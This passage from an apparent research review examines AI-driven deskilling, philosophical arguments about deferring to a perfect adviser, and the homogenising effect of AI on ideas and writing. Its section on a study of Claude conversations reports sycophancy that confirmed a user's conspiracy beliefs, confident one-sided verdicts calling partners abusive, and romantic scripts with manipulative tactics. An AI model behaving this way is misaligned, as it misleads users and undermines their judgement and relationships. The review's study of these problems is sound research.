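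These groups had between two and seven members, who had chosen their own approach, so the figures are suggestive at best. People who repeatedly asked the AI to fix their code had the lowest scores (24 per cent) and took the longest, but they may have relied on the AI because they were already struggling.

In Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, between a quarter and a third of participants on the first platform used AI despite explicit warnings not to, so the researchers changed platform and checked screen recordings. Liu and colleagues asked people not to use outside help and required answers as fractions to discourage calculators. Some participants may still have cheated, which could have distorted the results in either direction.

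*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna and colleagues, 2025) is better known but provides less evidence about skill. It recorded the brain activity of people who wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tool. The ChatGPT group showed weaker connections between brain regions and had more trouble quoting from their own essays. But the study had only 54 participants, of whom 18 came back for a final session in which people switched between using ChatGPT and writing without it. Its main measure is also hard to interpret, because we would expect less brain activity when a tool does part of the work, whether or not the writers had become worse at writing.

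### AI that teaches, and studies of longer use

In these experiments, people mostly used assistants that would give them the answer. AI that makes people work harder often helps them learn. Yao reports that Wambsganß and colleagues improved students' skills more with a system that gave feedback on their work instead of answers than with fixed, scripted support. Bao and colleagues found that AI trainers for a strategic board game improved learning and narrowed a gap between men and women.

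The evidence from chess covers a longer period. Gaessler and Piezunka estimated that training with chess computers raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players. As Yao points out, a chess computer replaces the opponent and leaves the player to do her own thinking, and tournaments ban computers, so she can't depend on one there. Someone using a chatbot can have it help her practise or have it do the work for her, and she chooses each time she types (whether developers can build assistants that favour practice is discussed below).

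People can learn even from ready-made suggestions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied a call centre where staff used an AI assistant. When the assistant broke down, workers still handled chats faster than they had before it was introduced. They had apparently learned something from it, or at least hadn't become helpless without it. Speed is only part of the job, but this is strong evidence that people don't always lose skill by using an assistant.

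One difference may be how long people used the AI. The call-centre workers used their assistant in their normal jobs, whereas Liu and colleagues and Shen and Tamkin observed people for little more than an hour at most. People hardly learn to use a tool well in that time, and such a short experiment cannot show whether a loss grows with use, levels off or disappears after a night's sleep. Liu and colleagues cite one trial that covered a longer period, in which Barcaui found lasting losses among undergraduates after AI-assisted coursework.

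Yao summarises a three-month experiment that Autor and colleagues ran with practising patent lawyers. AI improved the drafts that the lawyers wrote with it. In a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used it did better than the control group. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average, but more of them did either badly or well. Autor and colleagues think that AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others. If so, a firm that checked only the average effect could find it near zero and miss many people who were harmed.

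Yao's own study covers a much longer period, but Yao had to infer who used AI. It follows 10,419 users from 2018 to 2025 on Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete for ratings. Yao looked for a pattern that AI use would probably leave: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per solved problem and less rapid debugging. After ChatGPT's release, users who showed the pattern one standard deviation more strongly gained about 18 fewer rating points, a shortfall of roughly 6 per cent of the average gain.

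This association was smaller and not statistically significant among users who had qualified for two elite contests that ban AI, one for university teams and one for school students. Among those who reached the university contest and had started on Codeforces in the AI era, a larger shift towards the pattern was associated with higher team scores, though that result was borderline. Yao suggests that qualifying rounds without AI filter out people who use AI instead of practising and let through those who use it to practise better.

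That fits what Autor and colleagues found, but the evidence is fragile. Programmers may also solve a problem at the first attempt because they are good or have chosen an easy one. And the timing of the shift in how people practised didn't closely match the release of either ChatGPT or GitHub Copilot, an earlier coding assistant, so something else may have caused at least part of it.

### Doctors who already had the skill

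The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and their *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to later develop or die from bowel cancer. AI systems can help by marking suspicious areas on the screen.

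Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced such a system, comparing examinations done without it in the three months before its arrival and the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that 19 experienced doctors carried out these 1,443 examinations. The share in which they found an adenoma fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) before the system arrived to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648) afterwards.

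Accounts of this study differ on the size of the fall. The Hospitalist quotes the researchers on a "6% absolute decrease", meaning that the rate fell by 6.0 percentage points, or about 21 per cent of where it started. The review *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* puts the later rate at 22.1 per cent and the fall at 6.3 points, but the raw counts support 6.0. With so few examinations, the true fall could plausibly lie between 1.6 and 10.5 points.

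It's also uncertain whether AI caused the decline. The study had no random assignment and no comparison group of centres without AI. Patients may have differed between the two periods, or the season may have mattered. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. Even if it was, the doctors may have become less watchful rather than less skilled. All of them had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and it would be surprising if they had forgotten within three months what an adenoma looks like. A doctor who is used to seeing boxes around suspicious areas might search the rest of the screen less carefully. The distinction makes no difference to a patient whose adenoma the doctor misses, but a habit may be easier to reverse than a lost ability.

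In a Norwegian trial, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of examinations in which doctors found at least one polyp (a growth that may or may not be an adenoma) of five millimetres or more. Among the seven less experienced doctors, this share rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI and was 36.3 per cent after its removal. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first period and the last. Among the six experienced doctors, the share changed little, from 28.3 per cent before AI to 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent after its removal.

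Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when their unaided work got worse, while the Norwegians had stopped. Or the experienced Norwegians may never have relied on the AI, since it didn't improve their results, and so kept their skills. The trial also can't rule out a modest loss. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase, and doctors can get better or worse over several years for reasons unrelated to AI.

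*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies than doctors who had trained conventionally. This suggests that training with AI does not always prevent doctors from acquiring skill, but the study looked back at the records of only six doctors. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection rates without AI did not fall after AI was introduced.

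So the colonoscopy studies don't yet establish that AI makes doctors lose their skill. If the Polish effect is real, though, even a flawless detector wouldn't prevent the harm, because the patients who suffer are those examined without AI.

### Supervisors who no longer practise

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a general version of this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which concerned industrial plants and similar systems. Engineers automate the parts of a job they can, and leave a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But manual skills fade without use, so an operator who has spent a year watching is worse at running the plant than when she did it by hand. She also has to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which demands more skill than ordinary operation.

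Bainbridge saw that the problem would get worse in the next generation. The first people to supervise an automated plant had learned to run it themselves and could draw on that experience for years, but their successors would never have had it. In this report's terms, the first generation risks deskilling and the next risks non-acquisition. She also argued that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely get to practise on a real failure.

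Shen and Tamkin make a similar argument about software. As AI writes more of the code, programmers increasingly have to check it, which requires debugging skills. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the AI group fell furthest behind on debugging. A firm could have another AI do the checking, and this may well work for routine code. But someone who has learned to debug still has to judge whether that AI is good enough.

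Bainbridge's argument only partly passes the correctness test. The operator loses her skill even if the machine never fails, but the accident Bainbridge feared can happen only if it does fail.

Liu and colleagues argue that basic skills matter even if AI never fails, because people need some skills to learn others. In their view, a student who never masters fractions will struggle to understand algebra. One could object that AI can do the algebra too. The disagreement is then about which abilities are worth having rather than what happens to people's abilities, as it is with drivers who can't find their way without satellite navigation (discussed below).

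## Taking a reliable adviser's judgement as one's own

Suppose Ruth has an adviser that never makes a mistake. It gives advice only when she asks, tells her only the truth and will always be available. She asks it what to study, whom to marry, how to vote and what she owes her ageing father, and she follows its advice without asking for reasons. Every decision she makes is right. Owen, who has no such adviser, looks up facts and talks to friends but makes up his own mind. Some of his decisions, including his first marriage, turn out to be bad mistakes.

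Someone who cares only about how decisions turn out should say that Ruth lacks nothing. She doesn't even need the skill of deciding alone, because she will never have to. The case is artificial, but it rules out bad advice and lost access, so if Ruth's life still seems to lack something, the cause must be the deference itself.

Deference is much easier to defend when the adviser only finds the means to a person's own ends. If Ruth already cares more about time with her children than about money, the adviser serves her existing values when it tells her which job suits her. But if she asks how much her children should matter to her and adopts the answer, the adviser is supplying the values too.

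### Why deferring can be reasonable

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks what could justify subjecting one's will to someone else's. His answer, the *service conception*, is that a legitimate authority helps people do what they already have reason to do. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, sets out its two main conditions:

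- **Normal justification:** the person would conform better to the reasons that already apply to her by following the authority than by trying to follow those reasons directly.
- **Independence:** on the matter in question, conforming to those reasons is more important than deciding for herself.

Raz thinks that when an authority meets both conditions, its directive should replace the person's own weighing of the reasons it was meant to cover. He calls this *pre-emption*. If a doctor has already considered a patient's weight and kidney function in choosing a dose, the patient would count those factors twice by weighing them again alongside the doctor's instruction.

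A calculation shows why pre-emption can make sense. Suppose the doctor chooses the right dose 95 per cent of the time and the patient would choose it 60 per cent of the time. If the patient follows the doctor only when they agree, she will be right 60 per cent of the time, the same as if she had never asked. Overruling the doctor helps only if she can pick out the cases where the doctor is wrong. But pre-emption is limited to the question of dose, and the doctor's instruction doesn't settle whether the patient should want the treatment at all.

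Raz was mainly concerned with authorities, such as governments, that claim a right to obedience. Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, objects that a person's ability to help you act on your reasons is the wrong kind of reason to give her authority over you. A brilliant financial adviser has no right to give a client orders, even if obeying her could make him rich. This is a serious objection to Raz's account of governments, but it does little to weaken the case for following good advice. Ruth's adviser claims no right to her obedience, so Ruth needs only a good reason to listen.

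In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), Linda Zagzebski applies Raz's account of authority to belief. On her view, I should adopt an authority's belief if I conscientiously judge that doing so is more likely to lead me to the truth than working the matter out myself. The authority's belief then replaces my other reasons instead of being added to them. Zagzebski doesn't think this gives up autonomy, because I use my own judgement to decide whom to trust. She argues that anyone who trusts their own mind should also trust people who have the same abilities to a greater degree.

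Ruth's adviser clearly meets Raz's normal justification condition, but even perfect advice doesn't guarantee that his independence condition is met. Placani gives the example of a yacht club whose board bans inflatable water toys from the marina. A member who doesn't care about water toys loses nothing by leaving the matter to the board. But if deciding it herself were an important exercise of her autonomy, the independence condition might fail. Placani adds that people may have no way to compare the value of getting something right with the value of deciding it for themselves.

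If deciding for oneself has value, a perfect adviser would presumably know this and might tell Ruth to choose her own husband. So an adviser that answers every question is perfect only in a narrow sense, unless choosing for oneself never matters much.

### Understanding and authorship

In *What Is Enlightenment?* (1784), Immanuel Kant described enlightenment as leaving behind a self-imposed immaturity. He defined immaturity as the inability to use one's own understanding without someone else's guidance, and called it self-imposed when a person has the intelligence to think for herself but lacks the courage. His examples included relying on a book for one's understanding, a pastor for one's conscience and a doctor for one's diet.

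Ruth seems to fit this description exactly, but Kant's examples differ from one another in important ways. Few people now think it cowardly to follow a doctor's advice about diet, but many would be uneasy about letting someone else act as their conscience. Kant also blamed guardians who kept people dependent by frightening them about the dangers of thinking for themselves. That complaint doesn't apply to an honest adviser that is willing to explain its advice. To say what Ruth lacks, we need a more precise account of what thinking for oneself achieves.

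Alison Hills distinguishes moral knowledge from moral understanding in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). In one of her examples, Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat but realises that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. If the friend is right, Eleanor may well know that eating meat is wrong, but she doesn't understand why.

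Hills treats understanding why something is wrong as a set of abilities. Someone who has it can follow an explanation, give one in her own words, reach the conclusion from the reasons herself and do the same in similar cases. Eleanor can't do this, so if someone asked her about leather shoes or oysters, she would have to go back to her friend.

Hills thinks these abilities matter for more than getting the next answer right. People need them to justify their actions to others, and to act for the reasons that make an action right. Suppose Ruth visits her father because the adviser recommended it, while Owen visits his father because he can see that his father is lonely. Ruth's father might reasonably be hurt if he learned why she came.

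Hills's argument counts much more against Ruth's habit of never asking why than against asking for advice. Eleanor could accept her friend's verdict and stop eating meat today, then ask for the reasons tomorrow. An AI that patiently explains its advice might leave people with more moral understanding than they would have reached alone.

Even if the adviser explained everything and Ruth understood it all, one might still worry that her values were not her own. A plausible explanation is that she has less say than Owen in which values she keeps. He gave up his parents' religion after thinking about it for years, whereas her values would change overnight if her adviser recommended different ones. The worry can't just be that her values came from outside, because Owen got most of his from his parents, friends and teachers.

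A defender of Ruth could reply that her values change only when there is good reason to change them, since the adviser is always right. This reply is strong if every question of value has an answer before anyone decides, but some may not. If a person has two good careers open to her, neither may be better until she commits to one and builds a life around it. An adviser could then describe both careers perfectly and still have no correct answer about which to choose.

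### Enoch's defence of moral deference

In *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014), David Enoch argues that refusing to defer can put other people at risk. He considers someone who tends to support wars when they begin and later realises they were unjustified, and who has a friend whose early judgements are better. Enoch thinks this person should defer to his friend if he has to take a position on a new war. Otherwise he would accept a greater risk of supporting the killing of innocent people in order to rely on his own moral judgement.

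Enoch can accept much of what Hills says about understanding. Needing to defer on a moral question may be regrettable, because it shows that a person lacks something valuable. But it doesn't follow that he should act as if he had it. A bad swimmer should call a lifeguard to rescue a drowning child, even if it would be good for him to swim better.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much risk the value of understanding can justify. Enoch's argument seems convincing when a mistake would harm other people. It is weaker when the mistake would mostly harm the person deciding, since we usually let people take risks with their own lives for things they value. Few decisions affect only the person making them, though. Owen's bad marriage, for example, presumably harmed his wife too.

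Enoch's argument is also strongest when applied to a single decision. A person who defers on every moral question may never acquire the judgement she needs to recognise a moral question, or to tell a good adviser from a bad one. This could hurt anyone with a real adviser, though not Ruth, whose adviser is perfect.

### A drug dose and a marriage

Suppose a nurse asks an AI what dose of an antibiotic to give a 20-kilogram child. The answer doesn't depend on the nurse's values, a pharmacist can check it, and a mistake would harm the child. If the AI is more reliable than the nurse, both of Raz's conditions favour deferring to it, and the nurse seems to lose nothing by doing so, except perhaps some practice.

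Suppose a woman asks an AI whether to leave her partner. Part of her question is factual, such as whether she could afford to live alone. But the answer also depends on how much she values loyalty, passion or a quiet life, and the AI has heard only her side. She may have to explain her decision to her partner and children, who would rightly feel that "the AI recommended it" isn't an explanation. Even if she has the facts, making this decision herself may matter more.

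Medical decisions can also depend on a person's values, and it can be right to defer to advice about a relationship. A patient choosing a dose of morphine near the end of life may have to trade comfort against being awake with their family. And if the woman's partner is violent, following advice to leave could save her life, whether or not she understands all the reasons. Whether to defer depends on how much the answer rests on the values of the person asking, and on who would suffer if it were wrong.

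### Being in an adviser's power

So far, the adviser has been guaranteed to stay perfect. Without that guarantee, depending on it raises two further problems. The political philosopher Philip Pettit gives the best-known statement of one of them in *Republicanism* (1997). He argues that a slave with a kindly master is unfree even if the master never interferes with him, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. On Pettit's view, freedom requires that nobody hold this kind of unchecked power over you, however well they behave.

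If Pettit is right, a user who depends on an adviser could get only true, honest answers that she asked for and still be unfree, if someone had unchecked power over her choices. The company that runs the AI most plausibly has that power, since it can alter the advice, raise the price or withdraw the service. Honest advice doesn't interfere with anyone's choices, but the company could replace it with manipulation, and a user who consults the AI about everything would be very vulnerable to it.

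People also depend on doctors and lawyers, but other people and institutions can hold these advisers to account. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno argue that delegating to a human professional is usually partial and open to challenge, whereas delegating to a language model may be total, with opaque reasoning and no professional responsibility. This suggests that the remedy for domination is to check the adviser's power, for example through competition, outside audits and legal liability, rather than to stop taking advice.

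The comparison with a slave seems wrong for most chatbot users today, because they can easily switch to a rival. But Pettit's argument becomes stronger as leaving gets harder, whether because the AI holds years of a user's history, every rival relies on the same underlying model, or the user no longer trusts herself to decide.

### The checking problem

The other problem is that someone who can no longer judge an adviser's answers can't tell whether the adviser is still accurate. Suppose Ruth tests her adviser at twenty on questions she can answer herself, and it does well. By fifty she can't answer those questions any more, and the developer has replaced the underlying model many times. Her evidence is thirty years old and concerns a different system, so she is relying on luck when she trusts its advice.

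This *checking problem* undermines the case for deference on its own terms. Placani explains that, for Raz, people must be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate. She doubts that they often can, partly because it may be vague what counts as conforming better to reason. They may have grounds only for acting as if the authority were legitimate. Zagzebski's account also depends on the person's own judgement about whom to trust, and Ruth has had no practice in using hers.

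*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that people who supervise AI agents similarly fall back on poor substitutes as their skills fade. In the research it reviews, users took fluent writing or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy, and experienced programmers assumed that code was correct if it passed its automated tests. This is a position paper that draws on studies of varying strength, so it makes the problem plausible but doesn't show how common it is.

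One reply is that people safely rely on many things they can't check. Few passengers could inspect an aeroplane, so they rely on its safety record and on engineers who can inspect it. Ruth could rely on her adviser in the same way if independent experts tested it regularly. This reply seems largely right for drug doses, because pharmacists can check the answers and patients' recovery provides further evidence.

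It works much less well for questions of value. No later event will prove that the woman should have given loyalty more weight. Other people could assess the advice, but they would have to use their own moral judgement, and their assessment would be worth little if they had learned that judgement from the same AI. So the checking problem is most serious for questions of value, where deference was already hardest to defend.

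The checking problem, like Bainbridge's argument about plant operators, only partly passes the correctness test, because Ruth makes worse decisions only if the adviser is wrong.

### How people defer to Claude

Some people ask chatbots what to think and what to do, though nobody lives quite like Ruth. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the first large-scale study of how this might disempower them, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. The two lead authors work at Anthropic.

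Sharma and colleagues count a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't true to her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might persuade her that the forest is only scrubland. It might lead her to put economic needs above wildlife, although she cares more about wildlife. Or she might ask it to write her public comment and submit it even though it doesn't reflect her position.

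A transcript rarely reveals what a user's deeper values are or what she did afterwards. The researchers therefore mostly measured *disempowerment potential*, which means that a conversation could lead to one of these outcomes. They looked for three kinds:

- **Reality distortion potential:** the AI could distort the user's beliefs. In severe cases it confirms a delusion or makes things up.
- **Value judgement distortion potential:** the user hands moral judgements to the AI. In severe cases she does so systematically, for instance telling it that she trusts only its ethical guidance.
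- **Action distortion potential:** the user hands over decisions or actions that involve her values. In severe cases she does this in many areas of her life.

One Claude model removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A stronger Claude model then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of potential. Anthropic published these approximate rates in its summary of the study:

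| Disempowerment potential | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but many people use chatbots. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at Claude's rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential. Other chatbots may have quite different rates, because they behave differently and attract different users.

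The risk was highest in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, where about 8 per cent had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with about 5 per cent on health and under 1 per cent on software. The independence condition is also most likely to fail in these personal conversations.

Users generally asked for this help. They wanted to know whether they were in the wrong or what they should do, and they usually accepted the answer. When users delegated value judgements, Claude most often judged someone's character, typically that of a person in the user's life. When they delegated actions, Claude most often wrote a complete message or script. In one group of conversations, users repeatedly asked for romantic messages, and Claude supplied the exact words, the emojis and instructions to wait three or four hours before replying.

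A few users treated Claude as an authority over them. Some called it "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. Severe cases occurred in about 1 in 3,900 conversations. Among conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, signs of actual harm were more common when the user treated Claude as an authority or was emotionally attached to it.

The researchers also found signs that the potential had become real, for false beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and for actions in 0.018 per cent (roughly 270 conversations). In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write. Many regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". People who had acted on false beliefs mostly kept believing them.

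Sharma and colleagues found no sign in this sample that any user had adopted a value judgement at odds with their own values. That is weak evidence that it didn't happen, because such a change would show up only if the user noticed it and mentioned it in the same conversation. The researchers expect their figures for actual harm to be underestimates for the same reason.

### Which of these harms would survive accurate answers

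In most cases of reality distortion, the AI's answers were incorrect. The most common cause was sycophancy, as when Claude confirmed a user's belief that people were conspiring against him. Another cause was false precision about things nobody could know.

Delegating a value judgement can be harmful even when the AI's answer is good. Suppose a man asks whether he was wrong to miss a friend's wedding, gives a full account of what happened, and adopts Claude's fair and clearly labelled moral opinion without thinking about it. He still loses whatever Hills and Kant think people lose by deferring in this way. Many conversations in the study were different, though. Claude sometimes confidently called a user's partner abusive or narcissistic after hearing only one side, which was not enough evidence.

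Scripted messages can also pass the test. If a man asks Claude for a love letter and the letter expresses exactly what he feels, it is accurate and he got what he wanted. He still hasn't found the words himself, and the recipient may think he has. But some of the romantic scripts fail because they included manipulative tactics.

The regret is harder to classify. A user who was blocked after sending a message may regret following bad advice, and better advice would have solved his problem. A user who says "It wasn't me" is expressing a loss of authorship, which he could feel even if the message had worked. Sharma and colleagues don't report how many users made each complaint, so we can't tell how much of the regret would remain with an accurate AI.

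The study's categories also reflect one side of the philosophical dispute. Sharma and colleagues hold that each person must discover her own values, and that an AI which substitutes its judgement for hers risks disempowering her even if it means well. They give an AI the best rating on value judgements when it helps the user clarify her values and offers several perspectives. Enoch might prefer an AI that plainly tells the user she is about to wrong someone. Sharma and colleagues accept that deference is often fine, as when children follow their parents, and that in a crisis a user's immediate safety should come before her empowerment. Still, even a perfectly accurate count of disempowerment potential would include cases that not everyone considers harmful.

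Anthropic concludes that reducing sycophancy is necessary but won't be enough, because users often hand over their judgement voluntarily. This supports treating deference as a separate problem from false answers, although the study doesn't measure how large that problem would be if every answer were correct.

### Why users approve, and whether training rewards it

Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 Claude conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a larger share of thumbs up than average, for all three kinds of disempowerment potential. The pattern was consistent across topics, so it doesn't simply reflect people enjoying conversations about relationships.

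When there were signs of actual harm, ratings fell below average if a user appeared to have acted against her values or adopted a judgement that wasn't hers, but stayed above average if she had adopted false beliefs. This is good evidence that ratings can fail to reflect a harm that the user hasn't yet noticed. But people who rate conversations may be unusual, and the study can't show how the same users would have rated a less directive answer.

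Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, suggest another reason to be careful about treating users' approval as evidence. They predict that people who depend on AI for long enough will come to experience their dependence as a preference, which they call *preference inversion*. If this is true, long-term users could be satisfied because they have found a good adviser or because they can no longer imagine deciding alone. The model is theoretical, and the paper doesn't directly test this prediction.

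In the rated conversations, moderate and severe disempowerment potential became more common over the year, rising sharply around June 2025. The researchers couldn't identify the cause. Newer Claude models may have contributed, and users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. As Claude made fewer basic mistakes, complaints about those mistakes may also have become a smaller share of the ratings.

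High ratings would be a bigger concern if training on them rewarded disempowering answers. To test this, the researchers created 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit such answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each prompt, and a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers scored them. The researchers then used *best-of-N sampling*, which keeps the highest-scoring of N answers. If the preference model favoured disempowering answers, the answers kept should have been disempowering more often as N increased.

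The rate hardly changed. The preference model neither strongly encouraged nor discouraged disempowerment, which is more reassuring than the user ratings alone. But it also means training against this model probably wouldn't remove the problem. The prompts were unrealistic by design, and the AI that graded the answers was inconsistent. It sometimes graded identical advice differently because one version added a phrase such as "but you know best", which may do little to make a user think for herself.

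The main measurements have similar weaknesses. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95 per cent of the AI's severity ratings fell within one level of a human's. On a scale with only four levels, this counts a "moderate" rating as a match for "severe", so the rates for severe cases could be quite inaccurate. The initial screening also missed about a tenth of the conversations that should have passed it.

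The researchers analysed each conversation separately, which is the most important limit on what their work can show about deference. If Ruth asked about her career on Monday, her father on Tuesday and her marriage on Wednesday, each conversation might look like an ordinary request for advice. Only someone who followed her through the week and saw what she did would learn that she had stopped deciding anything herself.

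## How views, ideas and writing become more alike

Ruth's adviser hardly changes her town if she is the only person who uses it, but if all her neighbours use it too, they may start to write alike, think of the same options, take the same side and argue for it in the same way. How far this happens differs between writing, ideas, views and arguments.

### Wording, ideas, opinions and reasoning

Suppose the residents who are voting on whether to close the high street to cars first write to the council, each with an AI's help. Their letters could converge in four ways:

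- **Wording:** they use the same phrases, tone and structure.
- **Ideas:** they propose the same possibilities, such as closing the street only at weekends.
- **Opinions:** more of them end up on the same side.
- **Reasoning:** they reach their conclusions by the same route. For example, they all add up costs and benefits, although some would once have asked what the council had promised the shopkeepers.

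People's views, ideas and writing can each become more alike without the others doing so. Two residents might send letters in almost identical prose, one for the closure and one against it. Two others might both add up costs and benefits and still disagree, because one of them runs a garage. So the fact that people's writing has become more alike is weak evidence about their opinions.

*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) reviews research on language, perspective and reasoning. Much of the work it cites examines text that models wrote by themselves. Such text is weaker evidence about people, who may ignore a model's answers, rewrite them or ask different questions.

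### How researchers measure similarity

Suppose ten people list ideas for a charity event. Working alone, each person lists four ideas, and no two people share one, so the group has 40 different ideas. With an AI, each person lists six: five that the AI suggests to everyone and one of their own that no one else has. Each person's list is longer, but the group now has only 15 different ideas (5 + 10), less than half as many as before.

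This example uses a common measure, the number of distinct ideas in a pool. The measure is easy to understand, but someone has to decide whether similar ideas, such as a cake sale and a baking contest, count as one.

Another measure is average pairwise similarity. The *Jaccard similarity* of two lists is the number of items on both divided by the number on at least one. It is 0 for every pair of people who worked alone. Any two people who used the AI have seven different ideas between them and share five, so their similarity is 5/7, or about 0.71.

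People's lists can become more alike even as the group's total number of ideas grows. Suppose everyone listed the AI's five suggestions and as many ideas of their own as before. Each person would list nine ideas, and the group would have 5 + 40 = 45, more than it had without AI. But any two lists would share 5 of their 13 distinct ideas, a similarity of 0.38.

For longer texts, researchers usually use *embeddings*. A language model turns each text into a long list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with related meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The similarity of two texts with vectors a and b is then

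cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

This *cosine similarity* is 1 when the vectors point the same way and close to 0 when the texts have nothing in common. Researchers average it over all pairs (45 pairs for ten texts) or compare each text with the average of the others. Nobody has to judge what counts as an idea, but the score combines topic, length, tone and content, so a high score is hard to interpret without a good comparison.

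### Stories and brainstorming

The best-known early experiment compared writers with and without AI. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. They randomly assigned the writers to three groups. One had no AI, one could request a single three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, and one could request up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without being told that some writers had access to AI.

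Stories by people who could request five ideas from an AI scored 8.1 per cent higher for novelty and 9.0 per cent higher for usefulness than stories by people who had no AI. Usefulness here meant qualities such as suitability for the audience and for publication. People who did badly on a separate creativity test gained the most, while the most creative writers gained little.

The stories also became more alike. Doshi and Hauser scored how similar each story was to the average of the others in its group, from 0 to 100. Similarity rose by 0.87 points with one AI idea and 0.72 points with up to five. They note that scores in the group without AI spanned 8.1 points, so the increases were about 11 and 9 per cent of that range. A range isn't an ideal measure, because it depends on the two most extreme stories. The effect was clearly modest, and a reader who compared two of the stories probably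 wouldn't notice it.

The stories written with AI probably became more alike at least partly because of the AI's suggestions, since they were about 5 per cent more similar to those suggestions than the other stories were. But in this experiment, offering writers more suggestions improved the stories' ratings without making the stories any more alike.

Brainstorming experiments have found a much larger effect. Lee and Chung (2024) asked people to do creative tasks with ChatGPT, with web search or with no help. Raters judged the answers written with ChatGPT to be more creative. Prochazka, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A comment on "An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT"*, reran the analysis on the original data and got the same main results. The benefit ranged from fairly small (0.32 standard deviations) to very large (1.88).

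Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025) then used the same data to measure how much the answers differed from one another. In one task, people invented a toy using a brick and a fan. According to the Mack Institute's *New in Nature*, 94 per cent of the ideas from ChatGPT users overlapped with someone else's, and nine people independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". All the ideas from people without ChatGPT were unique. Across five experiments, ideas produced with ChatGPT were significantly less diverse in 37 of 45 comparisons.

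The toy task is an extreme case. Knowledge at Wharton's *Does AI Limit Our Creativity?* reports that one experiment showed no clear drop in variety, perhaps because its task left little room for it. The researchers also think some of the overlap arose because participants typed similar prompts, which is likely when everyone has just read the same instructions. People who bring their own problems to a chatbot would presumably overlap less, but students given the same essay question are in much the same position as the participants.

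Outside help doesn't always make ideas more alike. Axios' *Study* (2025) reports that people who combined their own ideas with web searches produced the most unique concepts. A search may lead different people to different pages, and they still have to develop ideas from what they find. Axios also notes that the experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's ideas were more varied than GPT-3.5's but still far less varied than people's, so the size of the effect may differ for current models.

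The effect should also depend on how many people use the AI. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that when everyone who adopts AI works with the same agent, quality rises and effort falls, but collective diversity declines as adoption spreads. The charity example shows why the decline may not begin immediately. If k of the ten people use the AI (and k is at least 1), the group has

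4(10 − k) + k + 5 = 45 − 3k

distinct ideas. The first user raises the total from 40 to 42, because nobody else has the AI's five suggestions yet. The second lowers it to 39, and each further user removes three more. An early user may therefore be right that AI makes her group's ideas more varied, even if the same AI would make them less varied once everyone had it.

### Similar answers from different models

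People could avoid some of this overlap by using different models, but only if the models give different answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested this with 100 open-ended requests based on those of real users, such as writing a motto for a social media page. They collected 50 answers to each request from each of more than 70 models, and reported detailed results for 25.

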